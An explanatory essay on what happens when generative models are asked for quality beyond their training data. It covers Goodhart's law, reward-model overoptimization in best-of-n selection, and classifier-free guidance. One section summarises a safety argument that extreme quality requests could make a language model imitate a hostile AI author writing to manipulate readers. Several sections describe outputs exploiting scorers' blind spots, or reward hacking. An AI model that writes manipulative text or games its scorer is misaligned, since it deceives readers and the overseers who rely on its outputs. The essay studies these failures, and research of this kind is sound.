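# Does asking a generative model for unprecedented quality produce better work or exaggerated signs of quality?

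## The question, and four ways a request for more quality can turn out

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of pictures, text, video or game moves to produce new ones. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the kind of thing the collection contains and low probability to everything else. The model then generates by sampling from the resulting distribution. This procedure doesn't select for quality. A model trained on the public web learns holiday snaps, stock photographs and the rare masterpiece in roughly the proportions in which they appear there.

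Conditioning is the usual remedy. The user gives the model extra information, such as a tag, a score or a written description, and the model produces the kind of output that went with that information in its training data. The caption "lighthouse at dusk" narrows the distribution to pictures with similar captions. A quality label narrows it by how good the work is. Developers label each training example with a number, bin or tag for its quality, and the user sets the label when generating.

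This generally works inside the range of labels in the training data, but what happens outside that range is much less clear. Suppose a model trained on pictures rated from 1 to 10 is asked for a 12. It might continue the trend and draw something better than any picture it was trained on, or it might draw another 10. It might also exaggerate whatever set the 10s apart from the 7s, such as richer colour and crisper edges, until the picture is garish.

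### How quality gets a number

Rating billions of pictures by hand is impractical, so Schuhmann's team trained a small model to predict people's ratings, a method that later projects adopted (*LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022). They trained it on 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 rated photographs, all on a scale from 1 to 10. Such a model is a scorer, which researchers also call a "reward model". The team then used it to score 2.37 billion web images. They had tried several designs and kept a simple linear one because its rankings looked best to them, although some others predicted the human ratings slightly more accurately.

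About 600 million of those images scored 5 or more, 12 million scored 6 or more, and only 625,000, or one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more. So data can become scarce well below the nominal top of a scale. With labels like these, even a request for a 9 may be for something almost absent from the model's training data.

Developers can use such scores only to filter training data, as the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion did when they trained its first version on images scoring 5 or more. To let users choose a quality level, they have to give the model the scores during training. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for the video generator *Open-Sora* by writing the score into the caption, as in "aesthetic score: 5.5", and the user can type a different number when generating. Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues (2024) built *IQA-Adapter*, which feeds numerical scores into an existing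 image model through extra layers.

Whatever the method, the model learns everything that tends to accompany a high label, and much of that is incidental. A marker of quality is a surface feature that often goes with good work without being what makes it good, such as vivid colour in a photograph or length in an essay. Abud and colleagues found that the markers a model learns depend on the scorer. When they increased the influence of the label, the version trained on one scorer tended to produce sharper images, while the version trained on the LAION scorer tended to produce stronger colour. Requests for poor aesthetics sometimes produced watermarks, probably because the training data included many watermarked stock photos with low scores.

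### Going past the data

Someone who wants higher quality than the training data offered can set a label above the training range, combine top labels that rarely or never occurred together, raise a strength setting above 1, or describe in words something no author has achieved. These requests require quite different things of the model, though people tend to call them all "asking for more quality".

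The literal way to ask for a 12 is to set the quality label above the range used in training. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (2023) formalizes this as asking for a target score z* greater than α₊ when every training example scores between α₋ and α₊. The model's input then depends on how the developers encoded the label. If they used bins or tags, the user can't select a 12 because no such label exists. If they put the score in a caption, "12" is text that appeared elsewhere in training with other meanings. If they used a true numerical input, it accepts any value.

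The chess model Maia-3, which imitates human players of a chosen strength, is a clean example of a numerical label. Chess players have an Elo rating, which runs from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. According to *Chessformer* (2026), the model represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for an engine-like 5000:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

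At 3000, γ is 0.4. If the human games go no higher, training never uses a blend that gives the weak vector a weight below 0.4. A user can still set the dial to 4500, where γ is 0.1. The resulting blend is a valid input, but the training objective does not constrain the output there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about requests far above observed values in control tasks.

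Combining top labels is subtler, since each label alone is within range. Suppose developers score pictures separately for sharpness, composition and colour, and the user asks for the 99th percentile on all three. If the scores were independent, one picture in a million would qualify. Real scores are correlated, so the true figure is higher, but the data can easily contain no such picture. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that diffusion models, the type behind most image generators, can fail badly on such combinations. In toy experiments on two-dimensional bell curves, the mismatch between generated and intended distributions stayed below about 0.65 for combinations within the training distribution and reached 4 for those outside it.

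A strength setting multiplies the effect of a condition without changing the condition's value. The main example is the guidance scale of classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with and without the condition. At a strength of 1, the model follows its conditional prediction. Strengths in ordinary use are much higher. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), which describes a later version of the video generator, uses defaults of 7.5 for the text and 3 for a starting image, and reports that a large image setting freezes the whole video.

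A written prompt is the least constrained way to ask a model for quality. It can ask for a proof of an unsolved problem or an answer from someone with an IQ of 9000. The model's training data includes every word in such a prompt but no example of what the prompt describes.

Most experiments raise a strength setting or combine top labels. Few set a label above the range, probably because most image generators already have a strength setting, while a 12 needs a model with numerical labels. Even studies that have such a model tend to stay within the range of the training data. Abud and colleagues requested nothing above the 99th percentile of the training scores. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised Maia-3's skill setting from 700 to 2500 and no further. Much of the evidence about the 12 therefore has to come from experiments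 with strength settings or combined labels, which makes the inference a bit uncertain. A 10 at strength 7.5 and a 12 at strength 1 may both push the picture in the direction that separates 10s from average pictures, but they are different computations.

*Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) describes an early exception, a face generator whose "smiling" label was only ever 0 or 1 in training. Its developers set the label to 3, hoping for a perfect smile, and to −1, which made the face frown or look angry. They judged from sample pictures that the model handled these untrained values well. A user who asks for more of a smile wants a more extreme version of the visible feature. Quality is a special case because increasing an image's colour and sharpness does not make the image better in proportion.

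### Four outcomes and a test

Asking for higher quality than anything in the training data can bring real improvement, meaning better work by a standard independent of the request. For *Transcendence* (2024), researchers trained chess models only on games by players below a rating cap, to see whether the models could outplay those players. They argue that this is possible when a model learns from many experts and then concentrates on its likeliest moves. The experiment shows only that a model can exceed the best player in its data. It didn't test whether asking for better play helps, because the models received no rating information. *Decision Transformer* (2021) gives better evidence on whether asking helps. Its model plays games and controls simulated robots towards a target score, and on the Atari game Seaquest, targets above the best score in the dataset sometimes worked.

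In a plateau, raising the request further changes nothing, and the 12 looks like the 10. In a breakdown, the output becomes incoherent or visibly damaged, without especially exaggerating the markers of quality. In a caricature, the markers are exaggerated while quality stays level or falls. The common explanation for caricature is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone selects or optimises for it.

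In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) plotted achieved score against requested score and drew three of these outcomes as a straight line, a peak near the best score in the data followed by a steep drop, and a peak followed by a level stretch. They then compared two designs on a simulated walking robot, using a dataset in which most runs were poor. When the target was set too high, the score of a plain network that took the robot's state and the target together collapsed, while the Decision Transformer's score levelled off. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer's attention layers could ignore an implausible target. They combined the target with the state so that it could not be ignored, and the altered model's score also fell quickly.

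A plateau may therefore reflect only the model's architecture. The same could well be true of the image model of Abud and colleagues, which passes the quality scores through a linear layer and then a normalisation step that fixes the scale of the result. After these steps, inputs of 100 and 1,000 come out nearly identical, whatever the model has learned about good pictures.

Those curves show no caricature because in these control tasks the requested score is the goal, so the two can't diverge. With pictures and prose, the score is a proxy for quality, so detecting caricature takes a second measurement.

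The test is to raise the request step by step, from well inside the training range to well past it, and plot the targeted score beside a held-out measure of quality, one that nobody used to label the training data or steer the output. If the improvement is real, both curves keep rising past the training range. On a plateau both go flat, and in a breakdown both usually fall. In caricature, the targeted score climbs or holds while the held-out measure levels off or falls, and direct measurements of the markers, such as colour saturation or word count, keep growing. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) similarly calls for a separate measure, because nobody can say beforehand how well a model will cope with labels much larger than those in its training data.

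Changing a single setting can produce several of these outcomes. Abud and colleagues requested high quality while trying nine strengths for their quality label, from 0.05 to 1. Scores rose smoothly at first and stopped improving at around 0.75. Above 0.9, artifacts lowered both the scores and the visible quality, even though the requested label stayed within the training range.

A gap between the curves doesn't prove caricature either, so someone has to look at the pictures. Abud and colleagues also tried a more direct method, which nudged each picture during generation towards a higher rating from one scorer. That scorer's rating went up and most other quality measures went down. But for some scorers the pictures had grid-like patterns that no one would consider a sign of quality. In those cases the method had exploited a blind spot in the scorer.

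The choice of held-out measure can decide the result. The LAION scorer tends to reward saturated colour, while the instructions for an AI judge in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) list unnaturally vivid, neon-like colour as a technical defect. Making a sunset more garish could therefore raise its score on the first measure and lower it on the second. *VisualPrompter* (2025) raises the related concern that training on an aesthetic score may favour superficial features over what the picture is supposed to show.

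Quality measures also become less reliable on the unprecedented outputs the test needs to judge. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation* points out that a scorer, like the generator, has seen no examples from beyond the training range and can misjudge them. Standard image metrics compare generated samples with real ones, but no real samples exist for a combination nobody has observed. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) tries to get around this by checking general realism and each requested attribute separately. Human judges and tasks with exact answers are safer where they are available.

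### The author behind the work

In AI safety, the question arose from a proposal for getting expert work out of language models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of text that might appear in the world, and a prompt as an observation. If the prompt is a document's title, for example, the model predicts how a document with that title would continue. Hubinger and colleagues hoped people could get human-level and slightly superhuman results by describing circumstances in which excellent work would exist. Their example was research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

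Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model began by writing that there is unfortunately no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what such an article would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after a research group in the field, the model instead wrote that the report presented a full solution, with a set of principles and strategies to follow. They acknowledged that they had elicited an article that claims to solve the problem, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. A confident claim of success is itself a marker of quality, and it is easy to produce. They also noted that an extravagant title fits an April Fools' post as well as a breakthrough.

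Their main warning concerns authorship. In 1990, they wrote, the likeliest source of an exceptionally strong chess game was an exceptional human player. By 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a machine. A good predictor weighs such explanations against each other, and the weighing follows from Bayes' rule, where q is the quality requested:

P(AI | q) / P(human | q) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(q | AI) / P(q | human)]

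Suppose AI systems wrote one text in a hundred. If AI and human authors reached a given quality equally often, the odds that an AI wrote a text of that quality would be 1 to 99. If one AI text in a thousand reached it, but only one human text in a billion, the odds would be about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the AI. Asking for that quality would then lead the model to imitate an AI instead of a human. Hubinger and colleagues feared that the imitated AI might be a powerful system with hostile aims, and that a "solution" in its style might be written to manipulate the reader. This could be dangerous even if the model doing the imitating were not superhuman.

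This is a rival to the caricature account. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a request beyond a model's ability would, in many cases, bring out the best the model can do. Quality would then level off, with an added risk about the author. They advised asking for less by trying a series of increasingly unlikely conditions, measuring capability at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves. This procedure is close to the two-curve test, but no measure of quality, held-out or otherwise, is sure to catch the danger they had in mind, because a manipulative text can be very well written.

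Hubinger and colleagues had only slight evidence for a shift of author. One GPT-3.5 model finished an essay on the future of AI with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." The same model gave the name Sophia when asked for the author at the top of the page. They acknowledged that fine-tuning might have biased the model towards calling itself an AI. The example also doesn't involve an extreme request for quality, so it bears only on the first half of their argument, that models can attribute text to machines.

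Both accounts can also explain the same text. Machine-written prose has its own habits, and a model that predicts what an AI author would write would presumably reproduce them. A reader could easily mistake these habits for exaggerated signs of good writing. To tell the two accounts apart, one would have to check whether the exaggerated features are typical of highly rated human work or of earlier machine text.

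## What probability theory predicts when a score is set very high

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that stops tracking its goal can become either useless or harmful. Probability theory gives more definite predictions, but it requires assumptions about how scores relate to quality. The analysis usually starts by imagining a generative model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. When a user asks for a score of 12, the model draws at random from all the works that would receive a 12, however rare they are. Under this ideal conditioning, the model makes no mistakes, so any fault in the result comes from the score.

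### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms that are often called by the same name. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise. Selecting the highest measurements also selects for high noise, so the goal is lower than the measurements suggest. They regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

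In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The measure may be a simplification that works only in the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to part of a gentle curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without improving their learning. Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents with goals of their own, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

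Conditioning alone can produce only regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, because an ideal model selects works that would have earned the requested score and doesn't change how they earned it. Adversarial effects can still enter through the training data. If photographers had oversaturated their pictures to win votes, a request for many votes would produce similarly oversaturated pictures. Causal effects require an intervention beyond conditioning, and raising the guidance scale is arguably one.

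### Quality plus noise

The simplest model of a score is S = V + X, where V is a picture's true quality and X is the scorer's error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = s / 2.

A picture that scores 6 therefore has an expected quality of 3 and an expected error of 3, because V and X have the same distribution and must add up to 6.

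Requesting a score of 6 still helps, because the resulting pictures have an average quality of 3, and only one picture in 740 is that good or better. But a user who expects a quality of 6, which only one picture in a billion reaches, will almost never get it, since the actual qualities vary around 3 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The shortfall is larger when the scorer is less accurate. If the error had a variance of 4, the expected quality at a score of 6 would be 1.2.

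With normal distributions, each extra unit of score brings the same increase in expected quality, however bad the scorer. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) uses this case to show that hard selection on an imperfect measure doesn't have to fail eventually, contrary to a common impression. In the two-curve test, both the requested score and the held-out measure would keep rising, with the held-out measure rising half as fast. Regressional Goodhart of this kind makes work worse than its score suggests, but it doesn't make quality level off or produce exaggerated signs of quality.

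### A marker that people like in moderation

Caricature becomes possible when a picture has a feature that people can have too much of, such as colour saturation. Suppose saturation and score are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. If a picture's score is z standard deviations above average, its expected saturation is 0.5z standard deviations above average. A picture with a score 6 standard deviations above average therefore has an expected saturation 3 standard deviations above average.

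Suppose people prefer a saturation of 1, somewhat richer than average. Requests up to z = 2 bring the typical picture closer to that level, and higher requests overshoot it. By z = 6, about 99 pictures in 100 are more saturated than people prefer, even though the model has done exactly what the user asked.

Whether the picture as a whole gets worse depends on how much else improves. Suppose that everything apart from saturation improves by half a unit for each standard deviation of score, and that a picture loses a quarter of the squared distance between its saturation and the ideal. Expected quality is then

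Q(z) = 0.5z − 0.25 · [(0.5z − 1)² + 0.75],

where 0.75 is the variance of saturation among pictures with the same score. Quality is −0.4 at an average score and 0.8 at z = 2. It peaks at 1.8 when z = 6 and falls back to −0.4 at z = 12, while saturation rises in a straight line throughout. The gain grows in proportion to the request and the penalty grows with its square, so the penalty eventually wins.

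The example depends heavily on normality and the straight line that comes with it. No one can check that line at the far end, because if scores were normal, only about two of the 2.37 billion images that Schuhmann's team scored would lie at least 6 standard deviations above average.

The line would also have to bend if the scores were honest human ratings. People who like saturation at 1 would mark down a picture at 3, so the highest-rated pictures would cluster near 1, and ideal conditioning would produce pictures near 1 too. Caricature results only if the score keeps rising with the marker after people have stopped liking the increase. A linear scorer such as the LAION one behaves this way for every input feature, because if a small increase in a feature raises the score, a larger increase raises it further. (Its inputs are a neural network's summary of the image, so colour affects the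 score only indirectly.) This is the first form of extremal Goodhart, in which a straight line is used to approximate a curve.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the first example, the normal distribution also makes very large errors unlikely, because the log-probability of a normal value falls with its square. If a total score of 6 comes from a quality of 3 and an error of 3, each lowers the log-probability by 4.5, for a total of 9. If it comes from average quality and an error of 6, the log-probability falls by 18. The even split is therefore e⁹, or about 8,000, times as likely.

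Thomas and Kwa contrasted this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which fall off much more slowly. The exponent is now −2√3, about −3.5, for the even split and −√6, about −2.4, for the single large error. The single large error is therefore more likely, by a factor of nearly 3 at a total of 6 and more than 60 at a total of 100. High scores then come almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, and error is the more likely source if it has the heavier tail.

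A rare fault in the labels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the scorer works as in the first example, except that one time in 10,000 it returns a random number between 0 and 10, regardless of the picture.

| Requested score | Expected quality, no malfunctions | Share of malfunctions among pictures with this score | Expected quality, with malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.2% | 2.0 |
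| 5 | 2.5 | 2% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 22% | 2.3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 88% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

The malfunctions hardly matter for scores up to 5. But genuine 8s are so rare that nearly every picture labeled 8 is an ordinary one mislabeled by a malfunction.

Thomas and Kwa proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to their post, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, restated it. The theorem requires V and X to be independent and V to have a finite mean. The error X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. Finally, the tail of V must be lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor, which means that for some p > 1

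tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V], the average quality of a work chosen at random, as t grows. This happens because a heavy tail becomes very flat. When t is huge, an error of t is almost as likely as an error of t − 1, so requiring a high total hardly favours a quality of 1 over a quality of 0. The theorem covers works that score t or more, but with smooth enough tails it also holds for works that score exactly t, which is closer to what a user requests.

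The companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. If the error X satisfies P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows, as normal errors do, and quality V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then expected quality rises without bound as the score increases, however light the tail of V is. If quality has a ceiling and the error is normal, the same argument shows that expected quality approaches the ceiling, which is one way a perfect model could plateau.

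"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to the average, because ideal conditioning cannot push expected quality below the average when quality V and error X are independent. For any given error x, the requirement V + X ≥ t becomes V ≥ t − x, and a minimum on V can only raise its expected value.

A perfect model trained on the broken labels in the table would produce an ordinary picture when asked for an 8, so a return to the average does not by itself produce a caricature. Exaggeration follows only if the large errors come from something visible in the work, such as strong colour that the scorer overrates.

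### How heavy are the tails of real scorers?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random word fragments, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

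Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best text they found scored only 1.9 points above Llama's average, although its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. If the scores were heavy-tailed, a text that improbable should have scored higher.

This is only partly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues measured whole scores rather than errors, and they note that a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. In 16,000 samples from a normal distribution, the highest value is typically about 4 standard deviations above the mean, so the samples provide little evidence about a request for a score 6 standard deviations above it. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

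If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, selecting for higher scores would keep improving quality. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that this prediction contradicts a well-known experiment.

### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a model generates n answers to a prompt and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. The best of 1,000 is roughly a random draw from the top thousandth, so the method resembles conditioning on a high score. Unlike setting a label, though, it never requires the model to go beyond its training data. Every candidate is an ordinary output of the model, so if quality falls as n grows, the scorer is the cause.

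Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller scorers, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then selected answers with a small scorer and used the gold model to rate the selected answers.

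They measured the strength of selection by how far it moves the distribution of answers from the model's usual one. The standard measure of that shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d).

The curve rises almost in a straight line at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The small scorer's own ratings, however, kept climbing. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

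A larger generating model didn't make the problem worse. Selection improved the answers of a model with 6 billion parameters less than those of a model with 1.2 billion, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both models.

Gao and colleagues used the formula from the first example above to show that normal, independent noise can't explain the fall. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. Their illustration is the saturation example with answer length as the marker. If longer answers are better throughout a scorer's training data, the scorer may learn that longer is always better, and selection will then favour answers that are too long. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

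They acknowledged that the gold model in this experiment is only a stand-in for people, so the curves don't capture any difference between its preferences and people's. To test conditioning more directly, they suggested requesting a series of scores from a model like the Decision Transformer and recording the true score it achieves for each, but they left that experiment to others.

### When the error depends on the work

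Kwa and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing that error and quality are not independent. The answers that a scorer most overrates may have features that people dislike. This seems to me the more important objection to the independent-noise model, since a scorer's mistakes are rarely random.

Dependence can do damage even when it makes the scorer more accurate. Kwa and colleagues gave an example in which quality is normal with variance 1. If the error is independent and normal with variance 4, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold goes up. Now make the scorer perfect for every work whose quality is above 1 or below −1, and leave the rest as noisy as before. To reach a high score honestly, a work needs an enormous quality, which is far rarer than a large error on a mediocre work. Nearly all the top scores therefore go to mediocre works, and expected quality can't get past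 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, but the gain stops either way.)

Conditioning on a very high score can also push expected quality below the average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case where the scorer is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors on bad works grow rapidly as the works get worse. Half of the bad works score far too low and half score far too high, so the highest scores go to the worst works. Expected quality then falls without limit as the score threshold rises.

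El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. In one of its cases, large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal's value is low, and the goal falls towards zero faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, so tail weight alone is a poor guide to how harmful optimisation will be.

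Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a simple form of dependence that seems to be common in practice. They considered problems with right and wrong answers and treated best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. With few samples, the higher mean decides the contest. With many, the larger spread does. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls, and the wrong answers catch up at about

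n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, n* drops to 7. Neither result requires a heavy tail. The same arithmetic applies to conditioning on a score, so at a high enough score, almost every answer is wrong.

To test whether real scorers behave this way, Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Right answers had the higher average score in every setting they summarised, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. As the number of candidates grew, selecting answers with these scorers often improved accuracy slowly, stopped improving it or reduced it, even where the probability that at least one candidate was right kept rising. Wrong answers with very high scores presumably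 have many of the markers of right ones, though Yano and colleagues didn't examine what those answers looked like.

### Later revisions of the curves

The rise and fall in quality that Gao found is one of four patterns listed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), along with steady improvement, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. The paper also proves that, for best-of-n and some related methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Quality that rises and then falls therefore won't recover under stronger selection, though quality that falls from the start may. The theorem doesn't cover methods that feed a label to a network.

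The amount of preference data also matters in a more regular way than Gao and colleagues could establish. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent normal value with standard deviation σ, and the scorer learns only from M pairwise comparisons. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the true gain can't exceed

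σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm makes this limit severe. Even if every answer were relevant, 300,000 comparisons could support a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations, so no method could reliably deliver a true gain of 6. Selecting more strongly than the data supports brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scorers of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest scorer, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root specifically.

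The right amount of selection may also differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the scores separately for each prompt and selected more cautiously where it was heavy. This method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Their scores have a fixed maximum, so "heavy" here means that many answers score near that maximum, which differs from the property in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

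### From ideal conditioning to a trained network

The results so far concern works that would actually receive the requested score, or answers that a model generated. A network given a score higher than any in its training data had no works with that score to learn from. Its output depends on how it extrapolates from the scores it was trained on, and it might do so in several ways.

A quality label might stop having any effect when the score is set very high. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often converge to a constant, close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. If a quality label worked the same way, raising the requested score far enough, say to 1,000, would produce an average picture rather than another picture rated 10. The finding may not carry over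 to generators, because it comes from networks that make predictions and a label is only one of a generator's inputs.

A model given a score beyond its training data might also produce something plausible, with no sign that the score was out of range. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, studied flow models, which generate by moving random noise step by step towards a finished sample. Training favours smooth functions, so a small change in the condition makes only a small change in the path. A condition just outside the data therefore leads to a path about as direct as a familiar condition does, and the output looks normal. They cite the weather model FourCastNet as an example of the danger. After training without the strongest tropical cyclones, it predicted mild conditions when one was approaching, which is closer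 to levelling off than to exaggeration.

The network might instead continue the trend. If saturation rose by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of score in the training data, the network might keep adding saturation at that rate. This would produce a caricature even if the human ratings were honest. The true relationship bends near the top, where people start to mark pictures down for being too saturated, but a network trained only on the straight part has no information about the bend.

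Better sampling may not repair such a fault. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* traces the failures on unseen combinations mainly to errors in what the network learned, which correcting the sampling process does not fix. The paper conjectures that in some settings no technique applied at generation time can efficiently produce the intended samples. Theory for reward-conditioned diffusion models likewise treats moving away from the training data as a separate source of error.

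Best-of-n sampling can distinguish a bad scorer from bad extrapolation, at least for scores that ordinary samples can reach. One could generate many pictures at a label well inside the training range, keep those that score highest, and compare them with pictures generated directly with the label set to the same score. If both groups are garish, the scorer gives high scores to garish pictures. If only the directly generated pictures are garish, the network has extended a trend that the high-scoring pictures do not follow.

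## Experiments that raise guidance strength in image models

Most experiments on the guidance scale amplify a caption or an object class rather than a quality label. Users still raise the scale to get better pictures, and this works up to a point. Beyond that point the usual complaint is oversaturation, meaning colour and contrast too strong to look real. This could be caused by how the sampler works rather than by what the user requested, even though the result looks like an exaggeration of quality.

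### How guidance works

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise. Developers add random noise to real pictures, from a trace to enough to hide the picture, and train a network to predict the clean version. To generate a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each of tens or hundreds of steps, the network predicts a clean picture and the sampler moves the noisy one part of the way towards it. The early steps settle the layout, and the later steps fill in the detail.

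The caption or class label is an extra input to the network. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed discarding that input at random during training, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a condition. At each sampling step the network makes a conditional prediction D_c and an unconditional prediction D_u, and the sampler combines them:

D_w = D_u + w · (D_c − D_u) = D_c + (w − 1) · (D_c − D_u).

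At w = 1, this is the ordinary conditional prediction, with no guidance. Above 1, the sampler goes past the conditional prediction, farther from the unconditional one. Some papers, including Ho and Salimans's, use 0 for the unguided case, so their scales appear here with 1 added.

A denoiser's prediction also gives the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy pictures, which points towards more probable ones. (This "score" has nothing to do with ratings.) By Bayes' rule, the difference between the conditional and unconditional score functions is the gradient of log p(c | x), where x is the noisy picture and c the condition. Guidance therefore pushes a picture in the direction that would make a classifier more confident that it matches. The intended result is a sharpened distribution,

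p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(w − 1),

in which confidently recognisable pictures become more common. This gives the Goodhart reading its starting point: the classifier's confidence is the measure, and a high w selects hard for it.

### A picture that is a single number

Suppose each picture is just a number x. All pictures follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and pictures matching the prompt follow N(1, 1). Adding noise of variance t widens both distributions to variance 1 + t without moving their centres. The guided combination of the two score functions is

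w · [−(x − 1)/(1 + t)] + (1 − w) · [−x/(1 + t)] = −(x − w)/(1 + t).

This is the score function of N(w, 1) with the same noise added. Because this is true at every noise level, the sampler draws from N(w, 1). At w = 7.5, a common default, the average sample lies 6.5 standard deviations past the average matching picture. Only about one in 25 billion real matching pictures lies at least that far past the average.

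The result is exact because the two variances are equal. That assumption simplifies the math but cannot strictly hold, because far enough to the right, a group distributed as N(1, 1) would outnumber the N(0, 1) collection that is supposed to contain it. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves a case with unequal variances, where all pictures follow N(0, 2) and the matching ones follow N(0, 1). The sharpened distribution then has variance 2/(w + 1), or 0.24 at w = 7.5. A deterministic sampler produces a variance of 2^(1 − w), or 0.011, and a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces about 0.14. Both variances are smaller than intended because adding noise to a sharpened distribution gives a different result from sharpening a noisy one.

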